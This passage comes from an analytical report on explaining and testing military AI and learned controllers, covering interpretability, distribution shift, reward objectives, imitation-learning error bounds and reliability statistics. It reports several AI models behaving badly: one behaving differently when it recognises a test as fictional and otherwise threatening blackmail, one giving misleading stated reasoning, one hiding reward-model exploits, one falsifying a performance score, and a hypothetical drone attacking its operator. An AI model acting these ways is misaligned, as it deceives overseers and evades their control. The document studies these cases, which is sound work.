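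Holding attention fixed causes another kind of failure. The model was asked in which year the Second World War ended, given three options, and correctly chose option B. It had used attention to find the right option, so the graph showed little more than features for the letter B leading to the answer "B". A staff officer who asks a model to choose among three courses of action gives it the same kind of task. Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to attention, but many questions about it remain open.

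### Reading the steps that a model leaves out

The strongest results of 2026 come from a method that needs far less labelling by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the same calculus as a gradient heat map. For each layer ℓ they calculated

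J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the model's activity in that layer at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its activity in the last layer at the same or a later position. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts to separate a pattern's general tendency from its effect in one particular text. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's own final step gives a ranked list of words that a person can read.

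For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 factual questions that each required one unstated step. It produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on each of two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

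These word patterns never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. To test whether they matter more than the rest, the researchers found a pattern for each unstated step without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of word patterns and a much larger remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the word-pattern part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the word patterns fixed, so the remainder had affected the answer mostly through those patterns.

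Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that after researchers deleted the most active word patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before. However, its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. The lens used to identify these patterns therefore seems to capture the part of the computation that matters most in planning. It misses much else because each pattern corresponds to a single token, and many concepts have no single token. In roughly the first third of the layers, its word lists are mostly unreadable.

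The lens also revealed a problem with safety tests. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of invented emails in which an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. The model never blackmailed the executive, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it started writing. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. A defence ministry that tests a planning assistant in a staged crisis could have the same problem, since the assistant's good behaviour might depend on signs that the crisis isn't real.

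### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An officer can read this text in seconds without special analysis tools. The text can also influence the answer, because the model processes its own earlier text when it produces each new token. But the prompt also affects the answer through internal activity that the text may not describe. A model can therefore produce a sensible argument that played no part in its answer.

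Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated reasoning differed from its computation. They asked the model to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and added that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

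Readers could not have detected this from the written value, because the true cosine, about 0.755, rounds to 0.8. The researchers therefore changed the user's suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 64, the model found 8 every time, whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a hint, the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

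Lindsey and colleagues chose these problems because they already suspected what they would find, so the experiment shows that written reasoning can be misleading but doesn't measure how often it is. Misleading reasoning would be dangerous in military advice. If an officer writes that a building is probably a command post and asks for an assessment, the model may work backwards from that guess and present the result as independent analysis.

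### Is explanation falling further behind?

Large models have quickly become more capable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, completed a set of robotics tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year before. Methods for explaining models have also improved. In March 2025 researchers needed hours to trace one short prompt, and by July 2026 they could automatically list unspoken words for any point in a text.

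These two kinds of progress have no common scale. Anyone can measure speed by timing a model and a human team on the same task, but nobody has defined a unit of explanation or what a complete explanation of a language model would contain. The rise from a "quarter of prompts" in 2025 to 70 per cent in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the first figure was based on the researchers' own judgement of what was satisfactory and the second is the share of successful swaps on short factual questions.

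Reconstruction error alone can be misleading. A larger set of features reduces the error but tends to make each feature narrower, so an explanation can become more accurate but harder to use. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

Comparisons between models on the same measure give conflicting evidence on whether explanation gets harder as models improve. Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the less capable 18-layer model and still almost twice the reconstruction error, which suggests that it does. But the Jacobian-lens swaps succeeded more often on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Neither comparison is decisive, because the models differ in more than capability, and a swap can also fail because a weaker model is bad at the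 next step. Explanation lags behind capability, but nobody has shown that the lag is growing.

Optimists argue that people can catch dangerous faults without a complete explanation. Their best evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a model that another team had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers. One supposed flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so asking it about them revealed little. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short chats, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

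Other laboratories have taken up the methods. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the Jacobian-lens findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic also suggests that AI systems could take over some of the work of interpreting circuits.

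This is a good reason to use the tools, but it doesn't show that they would find a fault nobody suspects. In the poem example, the researchers knew what had been planted. Anthropic also gives an example from its real pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model falsified a performance score while the pattern for "manipulation" was active. The falsification was visible in the edited file, so an auditor could have caught it without the lens.

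### Smaller networks on board weapons

The networks that recognise targets or steer drones are mostly far smaller than language models, with millions of weights instead of billions, and each does one job. Engineers still can't fully explain them, but can study them more easily than language models. A ministry that holds a network's weights can rerun it on altered images with little computing power, whereas one that buys a language model as an online service may have no access to the model's internal activity. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had identified circuits in vision models by using individual neurons that appear to represent visual concepts.

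For a learned controller with only a few inputs, engineers can even make the kind of complete plot that exposed the mislabelled addition features. If the controller takes in distance, closing speed and heading error, testing every combination of 100 values of each takes a million runs, which a computer can finish quickly. The plot leaves the points between the tested values unchecked and shows single commands, not whole flights. A network that takes in camera images has far too many possible inputs to plot.

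Some of the new methods are also less useful on small networks. A recogniser with five labels effectively has a vocabulary of five words, so the Jacobian lens would reveal little beyond the scores the network already gives. Such a network also produces no written reasoning, which could have given the operator a clue but could also have misled them with a plausible, false explanation. Training a network with most of its weights set to zero can make its circuits easier to follow, with some loss of capability. A ministry might accept that loss for a recogniser with a narrow task, but less readily for robot controllers that combine camera images with written instructions, because these are often built on language models and need much of those models' capability.

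## How learned controllers fail without an opponent

Engineers can examine a small onboard network more closely than a language model, but many of its faults still appear only in use, even without an enemy to cause them. The training data may omit important conditions, or the objective may reward the wrong thing. When the network steers, one small mistake can also lead to a lost flight. Much of the best evidence comes from driverless cars, because official investigators have published far more detail about their failures than about military ones.

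### Conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Ordinary tests easily miss its effects. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that engineers commonly split one collection of data at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same places, seasons and cameras, so a good test score is weak evidence that the model will work with others.

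Suppose a recogniser mislabels 2 per cent of images in clear air and 40 per cent in smoke. If only 1 per cent of the test images contain smoke, the measured error rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 2.4%

On a battlefield where half the images contain smoke, the same network gets 21 per cent of all images wrong. The shortage of smoky images in the training data also helps to explain why the network handles smoke so badly. These images added so little to the training loss that training did little to adjust the weights for them.

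Radar recognisers showed this weakness when Shaya tested them on new terrain. War also changes conditions while a weapon is in service. Colijn and Podar give the example of new uniforms, which can make soldiers harder for a network to classify. Their paper defines the risks of autonomous weapons clearly but illustrates them with invented scenarios, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, issued two recalls over conditions that a car meets only occasionally. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that several cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway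 Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. The fault in the flood case arose after the software had detected the water, so it is a poor example of failed recognition. NHTSA reports that Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. An army can also keep a weapon out of conditions it handles badly, but only if it knows which conditions those are and can wait.

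### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A cue that always accompanies the target causes trouble even when the test images look varied. Take the fuel tanks on concrete floors again, and let a very simple recogniser use two cues: x₁ for the shape of a tank and x₂ for concrete, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training should bring the score to 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else. If every tank in the photographs stands on concrete, and no other photograph shows concrete, then any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers.

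The random starting weights decide which pair comes out of training. Because the two cues always have the same value, the computer corrects both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them never changes. Two training runs could end like this:

| | Starting weights (shape, concrete) | Final weights | Score for a tank on grass | Score for bare concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
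| Run A | 0.1, −0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Run B | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the weapon attacks anything that scores above 0.5, then with the network from run A it attacks the tank on grass and ignores the bare concrete. With the network from run B, it does the opposite. Both networks make no errors on any test that uses images from the same collection.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification. Many models can do equally well on a test, and the data and the test don't determine which of them training will produce. The researchers trained each network several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on standard tests but differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from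 a type of camera absent from the training data.

Adding photographs of tanks on grass would remove the ambiguity in the example. But engineers can only do this for cues they have thought of, and a network with millions of weights can have many such ambiguities. Some are harmless. For example, the difference between run A and run B would never show at a depot where every tank stands on concrete. However, a ministry that retrains a network and gets the same test score cannot assume that the weapon will behave as it did before.

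### A software update and a stopped school bus

A software update can change behaviour that previously caused no trouble, as Waymo reported about its cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

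Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September, about a week after rolling out the release widely. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and linked 12 traffic citations, but no collisions, to the fault. Waymo did not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was a learned model. Either way, the feature for making room for buses worked acceptably with one set of predictions and failed with another, so testing each part separately might not have revealed the problem.

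Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, but its cars kept passing school buses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined one case from Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

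According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Counting violations cannot settle whether the fix worked because, as the Austin case shows, a remote worker's wrong answer and a prediction error look the same from the roadside.

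### Objectives that reward the wrong behaviour

Engineers can also train a controller by reinforcement learning, instead of having it imitate labelled examples. The network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives points according to a formula that people have written. The computer adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. If the formula leaves out something people care about, training does not reward the network for preserving it.

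In 2016, OpenAI described a network its researchers had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The network steered its boat in circles and hit the same few targets whenever they reappeared. It scored more points than human players without finishing the race. Colijn and Podar call this reward hacking and imagine a military version, in which a system tasked with reducing gunfire noise attacks building sites and fireworks.

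The clearest military example comes from a successful contest, the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, trained with reinforcement learning by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot by five rounds to none. It often attacked head-on and fired its gun at close range, which American pilots are not allowed to do in training because of the risk of collision.

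The program had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have, and nobody could die in a crash, so its tactics suited the contest. They might also suit a real fight between uncrewed aircraft, where losing a machine may be acceptable. But an aircraft that flew this way in exercises with human pilots would endanger them, and its designers would have to penalise that danger in the scoring formula or forbid the manoeuvre separately.

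A more famous military example was hypothetical. In June 2023 the Guardian reported that an American drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) traces the story to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, so it attacked its operator, who sometimes refused it permission to strike. After its makers forbade that, it attacked the tower that relayed the operator's orders. The initial story was retracted a day later. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had described a thought experiment.

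The story is therefore an argument about scoring formulas, not evidence of what any drone has done. A program could learn this behaviour only if the simulator let it attack the operator and doing so led to more points in some of its attempts. Wood argues that even a real result of this kind would be a reason to fix the drone and keep testing, since tests are meant to find such behaviour. He is right about faults that appear in the simulator, but simulator tests will miss a fault that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

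### How errors compound in a closed loop

Many learned controllers imitate an expert, which may be a human pilot or a slower program. The expert flies, and training adjusts a network to give the same commands in the same situations. Suppose a flight takes T commands, and the network gives a wrong command at an average rate ε in the situations that arise when the expert flies. Each step of the flight can add a penalty of at most 1.

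If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of wrong commands per flight would be εT. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is 0.1, or on average one wrong command in every ten flights.

In a closed loop, however, a wrong command can put the drone somewhere the expert never flew. The training data contain no examples from there, so in the worst case every later command is wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the resulting bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier and which follows from a short argument.

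Let ε_t be the error rate at step t, so that the T rates add up to εT. Until its first mistake, the network has flown exactly as the expert would have. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. This mistake can spoil that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 steps in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = εT²

With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100, a thousand times the earlier figure. It reaches 100 only if all the risk falls on the first command. If the risk is the same at every step, the sum is about 50. Few actual flights would be close to this average, because about nine in ten would contain no mistake and the tenth could keep going wrong until it ended.

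The upper bound of εT² is uninformative for long flights, because the total penalty over a flight of T steps cannot exceed T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore states the bound as the smaller of T and εT². At an error rate ε of 0.0001, the two are equal after 10,000 commands.

Ross and colleagues also cite an artificial problem, devised by the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen, that comes close to the ceiling. The network has to continue a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. One mistake reverses all the later outputs until another mistake reverses them back, and the expected number of wrong outputs is

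T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

For the same ε and T this is about 47.

A real controller often does much better, because feedback can correct errors as well as spread them. When a drone drifts to the left, its camera shows the target further to the right, and a competent controller turns towards it. Let d_t be the drone's distance from its proper path, and suppose that

d_(t+1) = a · d_t + e

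where e is a fresh error of 1 centimetre at each step. If a = 0.9, each command removes a tenth of the existing deviation, and the drone never strays more than 10 centimetres. If a = 1, nothing corrects the errors, and they add up to 10 metres after 1,000 steps. If a = 1.01, the formula gives more than 20 kilometres, which means that the drone would have crashed or lost its target long before.

Ross and colleagues prove a much lower bound, uεT, for controllers that can recover. Here u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.5. But ε must now be the error rate on flights that the network itself steers, not on recordings of human flights.

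The training method DAgger collects examples from flights in which the network steers. An expert labels each situation with the command he would have given, and the computer retrains the network on the old and new examples together. Its developers report that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

DAgger does not help when mistakes are beyond repair. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) points out that DAgger's advantage disappears when the quantity corresponding to u, the harm one mistake does even if an expert takes over afterwards, is too large. For example, even an expert may be unable to save a drone flying a metre above the ground after one wrong command. Attack drones fly close to obstacles at the end of their approach, when the operator is also most likely to have lost the radio link.

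### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators reconstructed how the software had labelled her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
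| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

The car reported no sensor failure. Its radar detected her from roughly 110 metres away, and braking at the software's own limit would have stopped the car from 45 miles per hour in about 30 metres once the brakes were fully on. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Each time, it treated her as a new object and assumed that she was standing still or would travel along her lane, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

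The changing labels are what one would expect from a learned classifier given an unusual scene. Uber's engineers, however, had written the rules that made the changes so dangerous. Under those rules, a new label erased the tracking history. The engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound a warning.

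NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the human operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It finds that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been watching the road. It also criticises Uber for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had already studied this crash, so its claim is little evidence of how the new software would handle other unusual sights.

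In a weapon, the code around the network can matter as much as the network itself. Engineers who expect a recogniser to keep giving an object the same label may write rules that work well in ordinary tests but turn a brief misclassification into a fatal error.

### Drone boats, rotors and ordinary faults

Public accounts of failed military tests are much less detailed. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, control software from the arms maker Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and stopped, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

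Anduril said that it develops its products by testing constantly and failing often. "We do fail… a lot", it admitted, as quoted in *WSJ*, Keegan's summary of the newspaper's investigation. This is a fair defence of failures in early tests, when people are ready for them, but a weaker one if the sailors were right that the company had misguided the Navy.

Nothing in these accounts points to a learned model. Boats that reject an input and stop are more likely to be following a programmed rule about invalid inputs, and the sailors' complaint about the configuration fits this explanation. Other failures had different causes again:

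- Anduril's Ghost X drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany in January 2025. The company blamed a rotor, Mid Bay News reports.
- Anduril's Altius drone fell from a height of 2.4 kilometres in a test in Florida, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, whose account does not establish why.
- During a Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Reuters reports that two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats.

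Complicated software failed without warning long before it contained neural networks. Wood recalls that in 2007 six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel and some communications systems as they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots got home, and engineers soon corrected the fault.

Investigators with good records can separate the two kinds of failure by replaying the recorded inputs and checking each part of the system. If a rotor broke or the code contains a mistake, they can find it and usually correct it without altering the rest. If every part worked as designed and the network still gave the wrong output, the fault lies in the weights. Engineers then have to collect more examples and retrain the network, which can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well. They must therefore repeat their earlier tests, whereas a new rotor needs far fewer checks.

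### High confidence, sudden onset and unfamiliar mistakes

A network often gives a wrong answer with high confidence. To turn its scores s into percentages, a recogniser usually calculates

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

for each label i. The percentages always add up to 100 across the labels that its designers chose. If a recogniser knows only "truck" and "tank" and gives a shipping container scores of 6 and 1, it reports 99.3 per cent for "truck". This figure compares "truck" with "tank" and does not measure how familiar the image is. It can even rise as an image becomes stranger. In a network built from the max(0, Wx + b) layers described earlier, the scores eventually follow straight lines as the input moves further in one direction, so the gap between them often keeps growing. A gap of 10 instead of 5 raises the reported confidence to 99.995 per cent.

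Some failures give warning signs. In Tempe the labels changed repeatedly, a clear sign that the classification was uncertain, and in Austin the car's software sent a question to a person. Designers can use such signs to make a vehicle slow down or hand control to a simpler safeguard. But the signs do not help if the rest of the software does not act on them or the person gives the wrong answer.

These failures also tend to begin suddenly. A worn bearing gets noisy and a tired pilot reacts more slowly, which gives people some chance to notice, but frozen weights do not wear out. A network can label thousands of images correctly and then fail on the next one because the light has changed, and a controller can fly normally until one command takes it outside the situations it was trained for. The school-bus fault appeared on Waymo's cars with a single software release.

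Learned controllers often make different mistakes from people. A human driver unsure whether the shape ahead was a bicycle or a pedestrian would still notice that it was crossing the road. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo did make a mistake, it was nearly always by being too cautious. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not equipped to use. The car stopped in a traffic lane, and a little over two minutes later two other vehicles collided as one tried to get round it.

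Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and the review found this figure consistent with the crash reports. A system can therefore be safer than people on average and still fail where a person would not. As a result, a commander cannot easily judge a network by his experience of soldiers. He knows that soldiers misidentify distant vehicles in fog and can plan for it, but a network might identify those vehicles correctly and then misidentify a truck in full sunlight because it is parked on a kind of gravel missing from the training photographs.

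## How testing estimates reliability, and where it stops

A commander who cannot judge a network by his experience of soldiers can still ask how often it failed in tests. Tests give a failure rate for the conditions that the testers sampled. The lowest rate they can establish depends mainly on how many trials they can run. That rate may not hold in combat if the trials did not closely resemble combat conditions.

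### What a run of clean trials proves

Testers first have to define a failure, for example that a drone attacks anything other than the truck it was sent to destroy. Suppose it fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is high, a long clean run is unlikely. Testers usually rule out every value of p that would have given the run they saw less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

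p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact equation gives these bounds:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing 99.9 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The confidence level means that testers who always use this method will set the upper bound on the failure rate too low at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this drone has a 95 per cent chance of being that reliable, because that chance also depends on what the testers knew about the drone beforehand.

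One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. If engineers retrain the network in response, they have a new network, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

For a system that runs continuously, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour, and the same steps give λ ≈ 3/t. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to computers that keep aircraft flying. Showing no more than one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running ten thousand copies side by side would still take 34 years.

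Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night, about 12.5 years.

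An attack drone that flies for half an hour does not need an airliner's reliability, but armed forces demand very low rates of some failures. Before fielding weapons that contain explosives, for example, engineers typically have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Engineers show this by combining tests with analysis of how the parts can fail, rather than by testing millions of weapons. Sparrow and colleagues recommend building the same kind of argument for autonomous systems. This will be harder for a neural network, because engineers understand how a fuze fails much better than how a network does.

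### Few firings and unknown conditions

A live firing destroys the missile, so testers can carry out only a few. Ten firings without a failure are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. Testers therefore add cheaper evidence, such as flights without a warhead and simulator runs, and have to argue that these results predict how the missile would perform in a real attack.

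The trials should also represent the conditions of use. A car maker can test on the roads where customers will drive, but weapons testers cannot run trials in the conditions of a future war. The overall failure rate depends on the mix of conditions, as the earlier example of smoky images showed. To calculate it for a war, testers would need to know how often each condition will occur and run a set of trials in every one. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability separately in each of 20 conditions would take 59,900 trials without a failure.

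The real number of conditions is far greater than 20. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as sun angle, snow, vegetation, wildlife and bystanders, and estimates that there could easily be billions or trillions of combinations. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling won't solve this problem, because the right mix of conditions to sample from is probably unknown even without an enemy. An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails.

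Most of those combinations presumably make no difference. Air pressure, for instance, should hardly affect whether a camera recognises a truck in snow. With a conventional weapon, testers can use physics to decide which combinations to skip. The Department of Defense warns that a machine-learning component may have no physical model that predicts its outputs, so testers have less reason to assume that what happened at two test points will also happen between them. Sparrow and colleagues point out that ordinary methods still work well for testing simpler automation such as anti-lock brakes, which work by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold.

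Soldiers also find new uses for weapons after testing ends. According to the guidebook, engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for stationary targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Those crews could judge each new situation themselves, but a drone that selects its own targets would need new tests before anyone could rely on it in a new role.

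### Simulators and trials that resemble each other

A simulator can run a million attacks overnight, but it measures the failure rate in its own version of the world. Let m be the share of real attacks that involve something the simulator leaves out, such as an unfamiliar kind of smoke. After n clean simulated runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3/n + m

If m is 1 per cent, the real failure rate could still be slightly above 1 per cent after a million simulated runs without a failure. After the first few thousand runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the simulator, and only comparisons with real trials can reduce it.

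Real trials can mislead too if they are not independent. A team that carries out 100 trials a day for 30 days has 3,000 results, but all the trials on one day share the same weather, terrain and crew. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of trials per day and ρ is the correlation between results from the same day. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials count for only about 275, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

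Correlation also matters once the weapons are in use. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly all at once. Suppose a force launches 100 drones a day and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the force loses about one drone a day. If the drones all fail, but only in a certain kind of light that occurs one day in 100, the force can lose none for months and then all 100 in one day. The average failure rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so a commander who sees only the average cannot tell which to plan for.

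### When old results stop applying

An update can also make test results out of date, as Waymo found when new software led its cars to pass stopped school buses. If a supplier updates a drone every 30 days, testers need about 100 failure-free trials a day to show 99.9 per cent reliability before the next update.

Engineers can avoid much of the work of retesting a recogniser by storing the old test images and running the new network on them, which takes minutes. A learned controller needs fresh flights or simulations, because its actions affect its later inputs. Stored images become less useful as a test with repeated use, because engineers who keep adjusting a network until it passes the same test end up fitting it to that test.

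If a system keeps learning in use, its test results go out of date even without an update. The Department of Defense says that test results for such a system give only a snapshot of its performance. In its example, a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and could then avoid passable brown soil. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) concludes that testers would have to retest such a system periodically and also predict what it might become. A military can avoid this problem by forbidding learning in the field, but the weapon then adapts more slowly to an enemy.

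### Covering combinations and searching for failures

Testers can choose their trials more cleverly than at random. One way is to cover combinations of conditions systematically. Take three factors with two values each: day or night, clear air or smoke, and open or wooded ground. There are eight combinations, but four trials include every possible pair:

- day, clear air, open ground
- day, smoke, wooded ground
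- night, clear air, wooded ground
- night, smoke, open ground

The number of trials saved grows quickly as factors are added. Testing every combination of 34 factors with two values each would take about 17 billion trials, but 33 well-chosen trials cover every combination of values for any three factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo of the US standards institute NIST studied failure reports from ordinary software in 2004 and found that no failure required more than six conditions together. If the same were true of a weapon, a modest set of trials would find most of its faults.

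Their argument applies to inputs with a small number of distinct values and to software whose behaviour does not depend on long sequences of events. Neither condition holds for a drone, because a camera image has thousands of continuously varying pixels and a learned controller works in a closed loop. A network that fails only in smoke over woods at night would pass all four trials above. Coverage also does not measure the failure rate, because the trials do not include each combination in proportion to how often it occurs.

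A program can instead search for failures in a simulator. It simulates a flight, measures how close the drone came to failing (for example, its smallest distance from a wall), changes the wind or the wall's position slightly, and keeps the changes that reduce that distance. If failures occupy one millionth of the possible conditions, random testing needs about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If near misses lead towards failures, a search that follows them may need only hundreds of runs.

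For some faults, results under nearby conditions don't show that the search is getting closer. For example, a recogniser may work well on every kind of ground except one sort of gravel. Engineers can work on fixing any failure the search finds, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless they know how good it is at finding faults. Sparrow and colleagues considered efficient search one of the keys to testing autonomous systems, but acknowledged that it might not be sufficient.

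### Sampling rare conditions more often

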